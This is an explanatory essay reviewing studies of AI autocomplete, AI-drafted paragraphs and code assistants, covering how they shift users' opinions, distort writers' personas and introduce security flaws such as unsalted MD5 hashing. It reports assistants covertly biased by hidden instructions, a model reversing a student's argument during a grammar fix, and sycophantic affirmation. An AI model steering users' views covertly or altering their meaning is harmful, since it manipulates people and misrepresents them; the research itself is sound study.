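*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

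People who had used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one step, or that one in eight moved from one end of the scale to the other. Autocomplete also shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did.

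In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. When a participant was writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal and typed "In my view," the assistant might suggest that it should be, "because it violates the Eighth Amendment". People who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote unaided didn't change their opinions.

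Dolan reports that opinions on testing shifted even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. This is the most surprising result, but Williams-Ceci's own description, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", could also describe an average over everyone. If the average shift was 0.45 and this 30% hadn't moved at all, the others would have moved by about 0.64, which is quite possible. The people who accepted nothing also aren't a random sample, because participants chose whether to accept suggestions. In the earlier study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, the people who refused everything were less keen on testing to begin with, and a shift among them would be harder to detect.

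Few participants in either study noticed the assistant's slant. Roughly three-quarters of those who had an assistant in the 2026 experiments called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 study, only 10% of participants whose views the assistant supported noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30% of those whose views it opposed. People apparently notice a slant more readily when they disagree with it, so writers are least likely to notice an assistant that pushes them further in the direction they already lean.

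Williams-Ceci and her colleagues measured opinions only in the short term. The shift might fade within days, or repeated use might add to it.

### Why opinions might move

The autocomplete worked better than the list of arguments, which suggests that persuasion by good arguments is not the whole explanation. But participants given the list may have skimmed it, whereas a suggestion appears where the writer is looking, when she is wondering what to say, so closer reading may explain part of the difference. Jakesch and colleagues also note that participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should have been gradual. However, the first suggestion could already contain an argument, which weakens this evidence.

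Another explanation is that accepting a ready-made sentence saves effort. The quickest writers in the 2023 study, who took less than 160 seconds, moved furthest towards the assistant's side. On a scale from −1 to 1, their posts differed from unaided ones by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. So saving effort probably accounts for some of the change in the posts. It explains the survey answers poorly, because ticking "no" takes no more effort than ticking "yes".

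The remaining explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci listed three ways this could happen. A person who has written that tests are fair may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with her own essay and adjust her opinion to match (cognitive dissonance). She may lack a firm opinion and infer one from what she wrote (self-perception). Or the arguments she has just used may come to mind more easily when someone asks for her view (biased scanning).

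Williams-Ceci said that the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations. The participants who accepted no suggestions might help distinguish them, if their opinions really shifted. Dissonance and self-perception both depend on what a person wrote, so they can explain such a shift only if the suggestions affected the sentences these participants wrote themselves. Biased scanning doesn't require that, because an argument that someone read and rejected can still come to mind later.

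### From having an idea to judging one

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people write with such an assistant. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant biased for or against it, then played each writer a recording of their session and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

Writers normally start by searching their own memories. One participant began by recalling how his wife had lost friends over political arguments online. When a suggestion appeared, usually a second or two after the writer paused, the search stopped. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Writers had to decide whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than composing a sentence, and many accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. They reworded the text to sound like themselves or added an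 example from their own lives, but they often kept the underlying idea.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The assistant suggested fake news, mental health and harassment, and the participant used them because "they weren't wrong". The planned benefits weren't wrong either, but the assistant hadn't suggested them. People who rejected a suggestion sometimes argued against it, and so still wrote about the assistant's topic. A person can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions from the ones she started with. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) makes a similar point about scientists who use AI to improve grant proposals.

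Bhat and colleagues reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's 2023 experiment to look for the same pattern, so their figures aren't a new test of it. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Much of the time they saved on typing seems to have gone to reading suggestions. Participants who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, or 1.65 times the odds when only the text they typed themselves is counted.

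These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. It based its suggestions on what the participant had already typed, so someone who began with addiction would also see more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because participants were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

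We can't tell from the tenant's email alone whether she would have thought of a seven-day deadline herself. These experiments, however, compared similar people who did the same task with different suggestions. The groups wrote about different things and later reported different opinions, so the software did influence what some of them thought. Most participants still felt in control because they could delete any sentence they disliked, but they didn't control which ideas the software suggested.

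### Warnings, and a chart of the AI's values

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterwards. They expected this to help because similar measures had worked against misinformation, but neither warning reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "and nothing helped." Williams-Ceci said more cautiously that the warnings didn't reliably reduce the influence, which leaves room for a small benefit.

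A short lesson reduced commission errors in the flight simulator, where a student who remembered it could check the gauge. A writer who remembers the warning knows that the suggestions favor one side, but she has no instrument to measure how far her opinion has moved. A disclaimer on a whole AI draft might have the same limitation.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better beside each biased suggestion. Evidence from the cockpit is discouraging, since putting the word "Verify" next to every directive made no measurable difference.

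Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tried something more specific than a warning. They put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and made a bar chart of its answers, including how it ranked family, work, religion and politics in importance. Then 149 people from India and the United States each wrote two short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave, with autocomplete from the same model.

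In the group that saw no chart, an average of 36.4% of the text came from the AI. Among people who saw the chart just before writing, the share was 23.8%, about a third lower. Two other groups first answered the 15 questions themselves, then saw the chart either alone or next to their own answers. They also relied on the AI less than the group that saw no chart, but the differences could be due to chance. Across all three groups that saw a chart, reliance was 20% lower on average.

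So a description of the AI's values may change people's behaviour where a general warning does not, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the three versions clearly worked. The reported statistics also imply that the test counted each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes a result look more certain than it is. The chart did less when people could compare it with their own values, although the researchers had expected the comparison to help most. They suggest that comparing values may have made the AI seem more like a person and therefore easier to trust, but they didn't test this.

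The two studies also measured different things. Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people kept, but not whether their opinions changed. If opinions can shift even in people who accept no suggestions, those who kept less of the text may still have changed their views. Most of the suggestions in the study were neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked mainly as a reminder to write something personal.

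Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help, so that he knows the idea was his. This would keep suggestions from interrupting him while he works out what to say, and it would give him a record to compare with the final text. It might not protect his opinion completely. The people in the second experiment had also stated their opinions before they saw any suggestions, though weeks earlier and only in a survey, and their opinions still shifted.

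### Whether this is automation bias

The term "commission error" is hard to apply to opinions about the death penalty, because no gauge shows whether the death penalty should be illegal. A participant who reads an argument, finds it convincing and changes her mind may have acted reasonably. The formula for how reliable an aid has to be can't be used here either, because it requires the share of cases in which the aid is right.

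A suggested opinion sometimes includes a claim that the writer can check. Whether the death penalty should be illegal is a matter of judgement, but she can compare the claim that it violates the Eighth Amendment with what courts have decided. If she accepts that claim without checking it, and it is wrong, she has made an ordinary commission error.

Most participants also wrongly said the suggestions were balanced, which was a mistake regardless of who is right about social media or fracking. In the 2023 study, raters found that only 8% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested were balanced. Participants could have discovered this from the screen by asking themselves what the other side would say. Failing to notice what the assistant left out resembles an omission error, except that the missing item is an argument rather than an engine fault.

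The 2023 study randomly assigned each person an assistant. The two groups were alike at the start and answered the same question, but their opinions differed afterwards. Although no individual's answer can be marked wrong, the merits of social media can't explain the difference between the groups, because they were the same for everyone.

Mosier defines automation bias by how people think, not by whether they turn out to be right, and some of Bhat's interviews fit that definition well. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing the tab key before reading to the end of the sentence, which is automation bias by any definition. Other participants read each suggestion carefully, decided that they agreed and added their own reasons. They weighed information, but mainly what the assistant had given them. Bhat and colleagues therefore treat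 automation bias as one of several causes, alongside people's tendencies to keep defaults and to judge fluent prose more favourably.

Automation bias therefore covers accepting a suggestion without reading it and, if the term is stretched a little, overlooking a counterargument the software didn't offer. It doesn't cover a participant who thinks hard about one-sided ideas and persuades herself. An alarm panel can make a pilot believe something false about an engine, but the pilot doesn't go on to argue for that belief in her own words, as the participant does.

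### Whether ordinary assistants lean

The obvious objection is that the researchers planted the bias. Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong manipulation to explore what such models could do. Nobody has shown that Gmail is secretly designed to steer its users' opinions on issues such as the death penalty.

The objection has some force. In the 2023 study, the model tended to follow the writer's argument until the researchers added their second instruction, so an assistant without such instructions would probably go along with its user more. Requarth reports a study in *Science* in which 11 current AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. An assistant that agrees with everyone wouldn't move a whole population's opinions in one direction, although it might make each user more certain of her opinions. The suggestions in the testing experiment were also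 about 24 words long, whereas Smart Compose offers only the next few words. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of gender bias in co-written text, cites earlier work suggesting that longer suggestions affect people's expressed opinions more.

But assistants can bias writing without anyone intending it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha studied writers in India and the United States in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). According to Gao and colleagues' summary, Indians who used AI suggestions wrote more uniform texts and described their own culture from a Western point of view. In Gao's experiment, Indian participants, whose culture the model represented less well, took 44% of their text from the AI, against 18% for Americans. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that AI-assisted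 writing in general tends towards particular word choices and tones.

This is good evidence that an ordinary assistant can change how people write about a festival or a meal, but only indirect evidence about its effect on their politics. Williams-Ceci said that other studies had found politically biased viewpoints in text from language models, and her experiments show that such text can change opinions when the bias is strong and consistent. To test whether an ordinary assistant does this, researchers would have to give people an unmodified one and measure their opinions on a political question before and after they use it.

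A company or government could deliberately bias an assistant. Jakesch's team did it with just two short instructions that users never saw, and most people who received the suggestions thought the suggestions were fair.

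## Paragraphs drafted by AI and approved by the writer

Someone who asks an AI for a whole paragraph controls the text mainly by editing or refusing it, whereas a writer using autocomplete still types most of it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, studied how writers use this control and what readers then think of the writers. Unlike the opinionated autocomplete, their assistants had no hidden instruction to favour one side.

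### A draft from a number, a list or a paragraph

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each received three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccination for all eligible citizens. For each proposition, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The software then sent one of these three to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. The model wrote a new paragraph if it received the rating or the reasons, and rewrote or improved the participant's own paragraph if it received that. Participants then edited the result until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

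Writers edited the AI draft in only 23% of the 4,503 cases, and a typical edited draft stayed about 96% the same. They preferred the AI draft to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in 21%. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't simply saving effort. Of those who preferred the AI draft, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did, or about a third of all cases.

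The drafts based on a rating alone come closest to the tenant's email. A writer who rates compulsory vaccination at 80 hasn't told the model why she agrees, so the model has to supply the reasons. Even so, whichever input the model received, writers edited fewer than 30% of the drafts and preferred more than half of the drafts to their own text. Unless the model's reasons often matched their own, many writers must have approved an argument they hadn't planned to make. Unlike the tenant, they had just written down their own reasons and could have compared them with the draft.

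### How readers saw the writers

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. About ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 questions about the text and its writer. The main analysis included the writers' edits and left out drafts that writers rejected in favour of their own text, so it covers paragraphs people might send.

AI drafts changed readers' answers to all 29 questions. The table gives some of the average changes on scales from 0 to 100.

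| Readers' impression | Change with an AI draft |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +22.7 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.5 |
| Text is clear | +9.0 |
| Writer is confident | +7.4 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | a little over +4 |
| Writer is angry | −3.2 |
| Writer is open to changing her view | −0.7 |

The odds that a reader would rate the writer as better educated were also 5.3 times as high with an AI draft. For example, if a reader of the writer's own paragraph had a 50% chance of thinking she had a degree, the AI draft would raise that chance to about 84%. Readers of AI drafts were also more likely to think the writer had a high income and was a native English speaker.

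Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that AI drafts made the impressions less accurate. So these changes don't seem to have been corrections, as they could have been if the writers were confident and well-informed but wrote badly.

The changes were about half as large when the writer had supplied a full paragraph, but supplying a list of reasons made little difference. Averaged over the 20 questions with a 0–100 scale, readers' answers moved by 10.2 points when the model had only a rating, 9.8 when it had a list of reasons, 5.9 when it had improved a full paragraph, and 4.5 when it had rewritten one. A writer can apparently choose every argument in a paragraph and still seem like someone else if the model supplies the wording.

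AI can change a writer's argument even when asked only for light editing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The revised reason supports the opposite conclusion, and the model removed "perhaps". Errors this bad may be uncommon. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied over 880,000 texts and found that AI rewriting generally kept the core content while making styles more alike.

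AI drafting doesn't always make people seem more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to an AI model. The 27 who used it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to take a neutral position. In the British study, the model always received the writer's position in some form, but these people could let it write without giving it one. They also chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have used it most.

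### Warnings, an instruction and a filter

Writers welcomed some of these changes. On a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 100, their average rating was 80.8 for AI making their writing seem clearer, but only 35.0 for AI making their politics seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore tried three ways to reduce the unwanted effects.

The researchers first tried warnings. Of 669 new writers, 499 had to acknowledge one before they edited the draft and again before they chose a version. Some read that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some read that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, and some read both. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of drafts and preferred 57.8% of them to their own text. None of the warnings significantly changed either figure, but each group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the researchers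 could have missed a small effect.

They concluded that ignorance was unlikely to explain why writers approved the drafts. That goes a little too far, because these writers, like the people warned about biased autocomplete, knew of the general problem but couldn't measure it in their own case.

Next, the researchers told the model about the problem and instructed it to preserve the writer's stance. This reduced the average increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. (The increase was larger than in the main study because all these drafts came from lists of reasons, which had produced the largest effect.)

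The remedy that worked was reranking, in which the assistant writes several drafts and a program picks one. The researchers trained two models on the ratings from the main study. One predicts, from a draft, where readers will place the writer's opinion between 0 and 100. The other predicts, from her list of reasons, where readers would have placed it if she had written the paragraph herself. For each of ten drafts, the program calculates

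d = |predicted opinion from the draft − 50| − |predicted opinion from her own text − 50|

A positive d means the draft makes her seem more extreme than her own text would, and a negative d means it makes her seem more moderate. The program multiplies the absolute value of d by 0.688 for a more extreme draft or by 0.448 for a more moderate one, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. It then picks the draft with the lowest result.

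If the opinion predicted from a writer's own text is 70, a draft at 78 has a d of 28 − 20 = 8 and a penalty of about 5.5. A draft at 61 has a d of 11 − 20 = −9 and a penalty of about 4.0, so the program picks it, although it is slightly further from her own text. Because the formula compares only distances from 50, a draft at 30 would have no penalty, even though it argues for the other side. The program relies on the assistant, which has the writer's reasons, not to write such a draft.

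Reranking cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. The drafts selected by reranking also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers tended to see these qualities in more extreme paragraphs, perhaps because a paragraph that commits to one side sounds surer and is easier to follow. People might therefore like an assistant less if a company made it more faithful in this way.

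### Trust and persuasion

AI drafts also affected how readers behaved. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20p for each paragraph and let them send any part of it to the paragraph's author. They told the readers that the author would receive three times whatever they sent and could return some. Readers sent 1.56p more on average when the paragraph was an AI draft. In a separate study, 7,996 people stated their opinions before and after reading a paragraph, and the AI drafts moved those opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

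Both effects depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer. For the pairs of paragraphs that differed most in the main study, readers sent 2.49p more and their opinions moved 2.87 points further with the AI version. For the pairs that differed least, they sent 0.58p more and there was no measurable difference in persuasion.

The researchers attribute the effects to distortion, but they selected the pairs by the average change across 20 ratings, including how clear and informative the text was. A large change may often mean that the writer's own paragraph was thin, and a fuller argument would persuade more readers even if it gave an accurate picture of her. The trust result is harder to defend as an improvement, because each pair came from the same person, and approving a draft did not make her more trustworthy.

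A writer who is happy with her draft may still mislead other people. She may also come to share its opinions, since Bhat and colleagues note that writing with AI can change people's views.

### Measuring reliance by shared words

An edit rate shows whether a writer changed a draft, but not how much of the final text came from it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried to measure this by comparing people's writing with an AI suggestion. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry, answered an analytical question about it, and rewrote its final scene from another character's point of view. Each person saw a suggestion for only one task, either a complete answer to the question or an outline for the scene.

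The simplest of their four measures is the Jaccard similarity,

J = number of different words that appear in both texts / number of different words that appear in either

Suppose the assistant writes "Please repair the heating within seven days" and the tenant changes "seven" to "two". Six of the eight distinct words appear in both versions, so J is 0.75, although she has changed the most important part of the request. If she instead writes "I need someone to fix my radiators inside a week", J is 0, although she has kept the assistant's deadline. J measures shared wording, so it can miss a decision that the writer took from the assistant.

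A measure of reuse also needs a baseline, because people writing about the same story use many of the same words. On the analytical question, people who hadn't seen the suggested answer scored 0.104 against it, and those who had seen it scored 0.128, so less than a fifth of the second group's score came from seeing the suggestion. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of analysts who investigate possible cyberattacks, uses a reuse score on which a report that an analyst has rewritten from scratch still gets about 50%.

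Welzel and Vincent also found that the complete answer brought people's sentence structure and positive or negative tone closer to the AI's, but a measure of overall meaning showed no significant change. The outline measurably affected only tone. This might be a reason to offer outlines instead of finished text, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the form of help from that of the task. They call their results exploratory because the study had 47 people and several related tests.

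They call what they measured "adoption" rather than over-reliance because every suggestion in their study was accurate, so copying one may have been a good choice. They later built an editor that shows the overlap as people write, and tried it with four students. One student worked to lower the scores, while another saw the same display and decided that he or she could rely on the AI more.

### Over-reliance or preference

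The low edit rate in the British study could mean that writers relied on the drafts too much. They objected to seeming more extreme, yet approved paragraphs that on average made them seem so. If the weight of 0.688 in the reranking formula is the share of writers who objected, about 69% of the drafts went to objectors. Writers rejected only 16% of drafts in favour of their own text, so even if every rejection came from an objector, objectors approved about 53% of all drafts. Some of those drafts may have made their writers seem more moderate, however, so these figures don't show how many people approved a change they disliked.

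Other research suggests that people have trouble seeing how an AI draft has affected their writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of texts in which they wanted to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' own style, as measured by a model that compares authors' writing habits. But the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to anything the participants had written unaided, even though the participants considered them just as representative of their style. One could reply that people can judge what sounds like them better than a model can.

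*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that authors' edits to AI-written abstracts depended on their writing expertise, and that frequent users of AI edited no differently from other people. Some writers may therefore leave a draft alone because they can't see what an expert would change.

The low edit rate could also mean that writers liked what they read. Writers who disliked the AI draft could choose their own finished paragraph with one click, so they had little reason to repair the draft. People do edit worse drafts more. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners writing audio descriptions, which tell blind viewers what is on the screen, deleted and rewrote much less of the better drafts, but could still miss subtle inaccuracies in those drafts.

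The security analysts were also selective. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* scored how much of the AI's draft they kept in 108 reports. They kept at least 95% in 59 reports, but less than 75% in 28. When they used only part of a draft, they most often kept its analysis and removed the action it recommended. They wrote these reports at work, where a mistake matters more than in an online experiment.

People may also notice what they are losing and accept it. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users more often said their essay was less creative and not in their own voice, but according to The News' *Is AI changing how we think?*, they were about as satisfied with the result as the other participants. They might have wanted something different if originality had mattered more. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes people who based their text heavily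 on AI drafts but felt in control, and who saw their role differently when they had an incentive to be original. Participants in the British study had no such incentive and didn't have to defend their paragraphs to a friend or an employer. Röttger and colleagues accept that people might edit more when more is at stake.

So many writers probably chose the draft because it was clearer and more informative, and they valued both. That preference explains the loss of accuracy less well. A writer who says that a draft reflects her opinion better may be right about the arguments but wrong about how extreme or confident she will seem to a stranger. In that case, approving the draft is partly a reasonable choice and partly a mistake about its effect, which she can't discover by rereading it.

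None of this shows how carefully the writers checked the drafts, because the researchers didn't plant any errors in them. They could test this by adding a reason that contradicts the writer's own list, much as the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan added errors to diagnoses. A writer who left that reason in and still held her original view when asked later would have made a commission error, because the correct information was in her own notes.

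## Code suggestions, security and understanding

The writers in the British study couldn't tell from rereading a draft how extreme they would seem to strangers. A programmer who accepts AI-written code can at least run it, and if it crashes or prints the wrong total, she knows within seconds. But running the code shows only what it does with the inputs she tries, and some of the worst faults have no visible effect until somebody attacks the program.

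### From grey text to working code

GitHub Copilot, released to the public in June 2022, suggests code inside the programmer's editor much as Gmail suggests phrases. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, built a close imitation for an experiment. When the programmer stops typing for three-quarters of a second, their software sends a language model the text before her cursor, up to 1,800 tokens (fragments of about four characters each). The model's continuation, at most 64 tokens (a few lines), then appears in grey. She presses the space bar to accept it or keeps typing to reject it.

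A programmer can accept a suggestion with one keystroke, but checking it takes much longer. She can read the code to work out what each line does and whether she wants that. In principle, reading can reveal any fault, but only if she knows enough to recognise it. She can also run the code, which shows whether it starts and what it does with one input. Or she can write tests, small programs that feed the code chosen inputs and compare the results with answers she has worked out beforehand. Tests are quick to repeat, but they find only the faults that make one of those results wrong.

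In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from coding agents and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that the code was correct.

### A password store that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer is building a website where tenants report repairs, and she asks an assistant for code that registers users and logs them in. It suggests this:

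```python
import hashlib
accounts = {}

def register(name, password):
    accounts[name] = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

def log_in(name, password):
    return accounts.get(name) == hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

MD5 is a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that nobody can simply convert back. The site stores this string instead of the password. When a tenant logs in, the program hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored string.

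The programmer writes three tests, and the code passes them all. It accepts the right password and rejects a wrong password and an unregistered username.

The fault matters only if someone steals the list of accounts. The thief can then hash likely passwords and look for matches, and MD5 is very fast. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, passwords of eight lower-case letters. A computer that tries 10 billion a second can find every such password on the list in 21 seconds. A hash function made for passwords is deliberately slow. It also mixes a different random text, called a salt, into each password, so the thief has to start again for every account. If the slower function limits the thief to 10,000 guesses a second, the same search takes about 242 days per account.

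Code with a proper password hash would pass the same three tests, so the tests can't distinguish it from the MD5 version. More generally, let q be the probability that a piece of code has a certain flaw, s the probability that flawed code passes the tests, and t the probability that sound code passes. After a pass, the probability of the flaw is

q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × t)

If s and t are equal, this equals q, and the programmer knows no more about the flaw than she did before. She could write a test that finds it, for example by registering two users with the same password and checking that the stored strings differ. But she would only think of this if she already knew about salts, and then she would probably have noticed "md5" in the code.

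A passing test is therefore weaker evidence than a gauge in Skitka's flight simulator, which was always right and showed the fault whether or not the student had thought of it. Sandoval's results suggest this is a problem in practice. Their counts imply that functions that passed the basic tests averaged 2.2 severe security flaws each, while those that compiled but failed averaged 2.1. One student handed in exactly the code the assistant had suggested for printing an item on a shopping list. It passed, but a long enough item name would overrun the memory set aside for it, a kind of flaw ranked most dangerous on a standard industry list.

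Sandoval and colleagues use the hash function MD5 as an example to explain why language models suggest insecure code. Programmers once widely used MD5 to protect passwords. It is no longer safe, but the public code that models learn from still contains many examples of it.

### Less secure answers and more confidence

In the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people, most of them students, to solve "security-related programming problems" in up to two hours. They randomly gave 33 of them an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. The assistant ran in a separate window, from which participants could copy its answers. The other 14 had no assistant, but everyone could search the internet.

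The researchers analysed five tasks and judged each answer by hand.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a secret key (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name and age to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

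On the file task, the assistant's code often checked only that the file's address began with "/safedir", the permitted folder. An address such as "/safedir/../private" passes this check, although the two dots lead back out of the folder. People who solved the task securely already knew that a program must first work out where an address leads, or learned it while searching online. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less, which would be automation bias in Mosier's original sense.

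One participant in the signing task received a correct but insecure answer that was missing a line. The participant worked out from the error message what to add, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the code. The participant didn't accept the suggestion blindly, but none of these checks could reveal the flaw, an unsafe source of random numbers.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who gave insecure answers to the file task trusted it much more than those who gave secure ones (4.0 against 1.5 on a rating scale). As with the cockpit students, this doesn't prove that distrust protects people, because finding a flaw also gives people a reason to distrust the assistant.

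The evidence on security is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. On the signing task, 3% is one person and 21% is three. When the researchers combined all five tasks and allowed for people's experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The database results are also inconsistent. Among people with the assistant, 36% wrote code that let an attacker slip commands into the database through the name field. For people without it, Perry and colleagues give 7% in their text but 21% in their results table. The difference is statistically significant if the correct figure is 7%, but could easily be chance if it is 21%.

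### The contrary result in C

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers must manage the computer's memory themselves. Half had access to the imitation of Copilot. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and noted each security flaw.

They borrowed their main test from drug trials, where researchers ask whether a treatment's side effects stay within a tolerable limit. Their limit was 10% more severe flaws per line of code than students without the assistant produced. For functions that compiled, the assisted students' rate was significantly below this limit (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the tests, the result just missed significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted students' average rate was 22% lower than the other students'.

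The assisted students had fewer flaws per line but more per function. Among functions that passed, theirs averaged 2.24 severe flaws and the other students' averaged 2.14. The difference is small either way. The assisted students also finished more functions, so they handed in more severe flaws in total.

The researchers traced the source of the flaws in the assisted students' code. Students had typed 60% of the code themselves, and it contained 63% of the flaws. About 34% of the code came from suggestions, edited or not, and contained 36% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as insecure per line as the students' own.

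The suggestions could still introduce flaws. One common mistake was to store the memory address of an item's name instead of a copy of the name, which fails if the program later reuses that memory. For 17 of the 24 students whose code had this flaw, it first appeared in a suggestion. When a student made the mistake first, the model usually went on to suggest it elsewhere, because it continues whatever code it receives. One student saw 69 suggestions with the flaw, accepted five, and had four instances in the finished file.

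### Why the two experiments disagree

The programming language may help explain why Perry's and Sandoval's results differ. Perry and colleagues noted that Sandoval's result came from C alone, and in Perry's experiment the only task in C was also the only one on which the assistant didn't seem to make answers less secure. However, none of the secure answers from people with the assistant solved that task in full, and solving an easier version leaves less room for mistakes.

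To encrypt text safely in Python, a programmer mainly needs to know which library to use and how. She can look this up, but has less reason to if an assistant suggests a plausible library. Safe C requires care with memory on nearly every line, and Sandoval's students were bad at this with or without help. Wrong advice does less harm to people who would have gone wrong anyway, as the prescribing students' results showed. In Perry's encryption task, 43% of the unaided participants got it right, so wrong suggestions could do more harm there.

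The experiments also used different models and differed in other ways that could have affected the results. Perry's participants had two hours and could copy a whole answer, while Sandoval's had two weeks and saw a few lines at a time. Perry and colleagues counted people who gave a secure answer, so one mistake was enough to fail, whereas Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line. The two results are compatible if assistants do the most harm where security depends on one fact that the programmer could otherwise have looked up.

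### Reading less and running more

Neither experiment measured how closely people read the code. For *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) tracked the eyes of students writing a Minesweeper game in Python. Each spent 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner, typing for half that time and watching and commenting for the other half. Al Madi had usable eye recordings from 15 of the 21 students.

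The students looked at each token of code for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 when they typed with a partner and 664 when they watched. Al Madi suggests automation bias as a possible explanation, and he saw some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection. But the students also produced more code with Copilot, so they had more to read in the same time. A human partner who talks about the code may also direct their attention to it. And the figures cover all the code on the screen, so they don't measure how long students looked at the suggestions.

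A newer study, *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that people using AI read less but did more checking of other kinds. It recorded 76 people doing a 25-minute programming task, 62 of them with any AI tools they liked. Participants then watched their recordings and labelled what they had been doing in each stretch. The share of stretches spent reading was about 15 percentage points lower for people with AI than for those without. The share spent running code was about 10 points higher, and the share spent evaluating suggestions was about 7 points higher.

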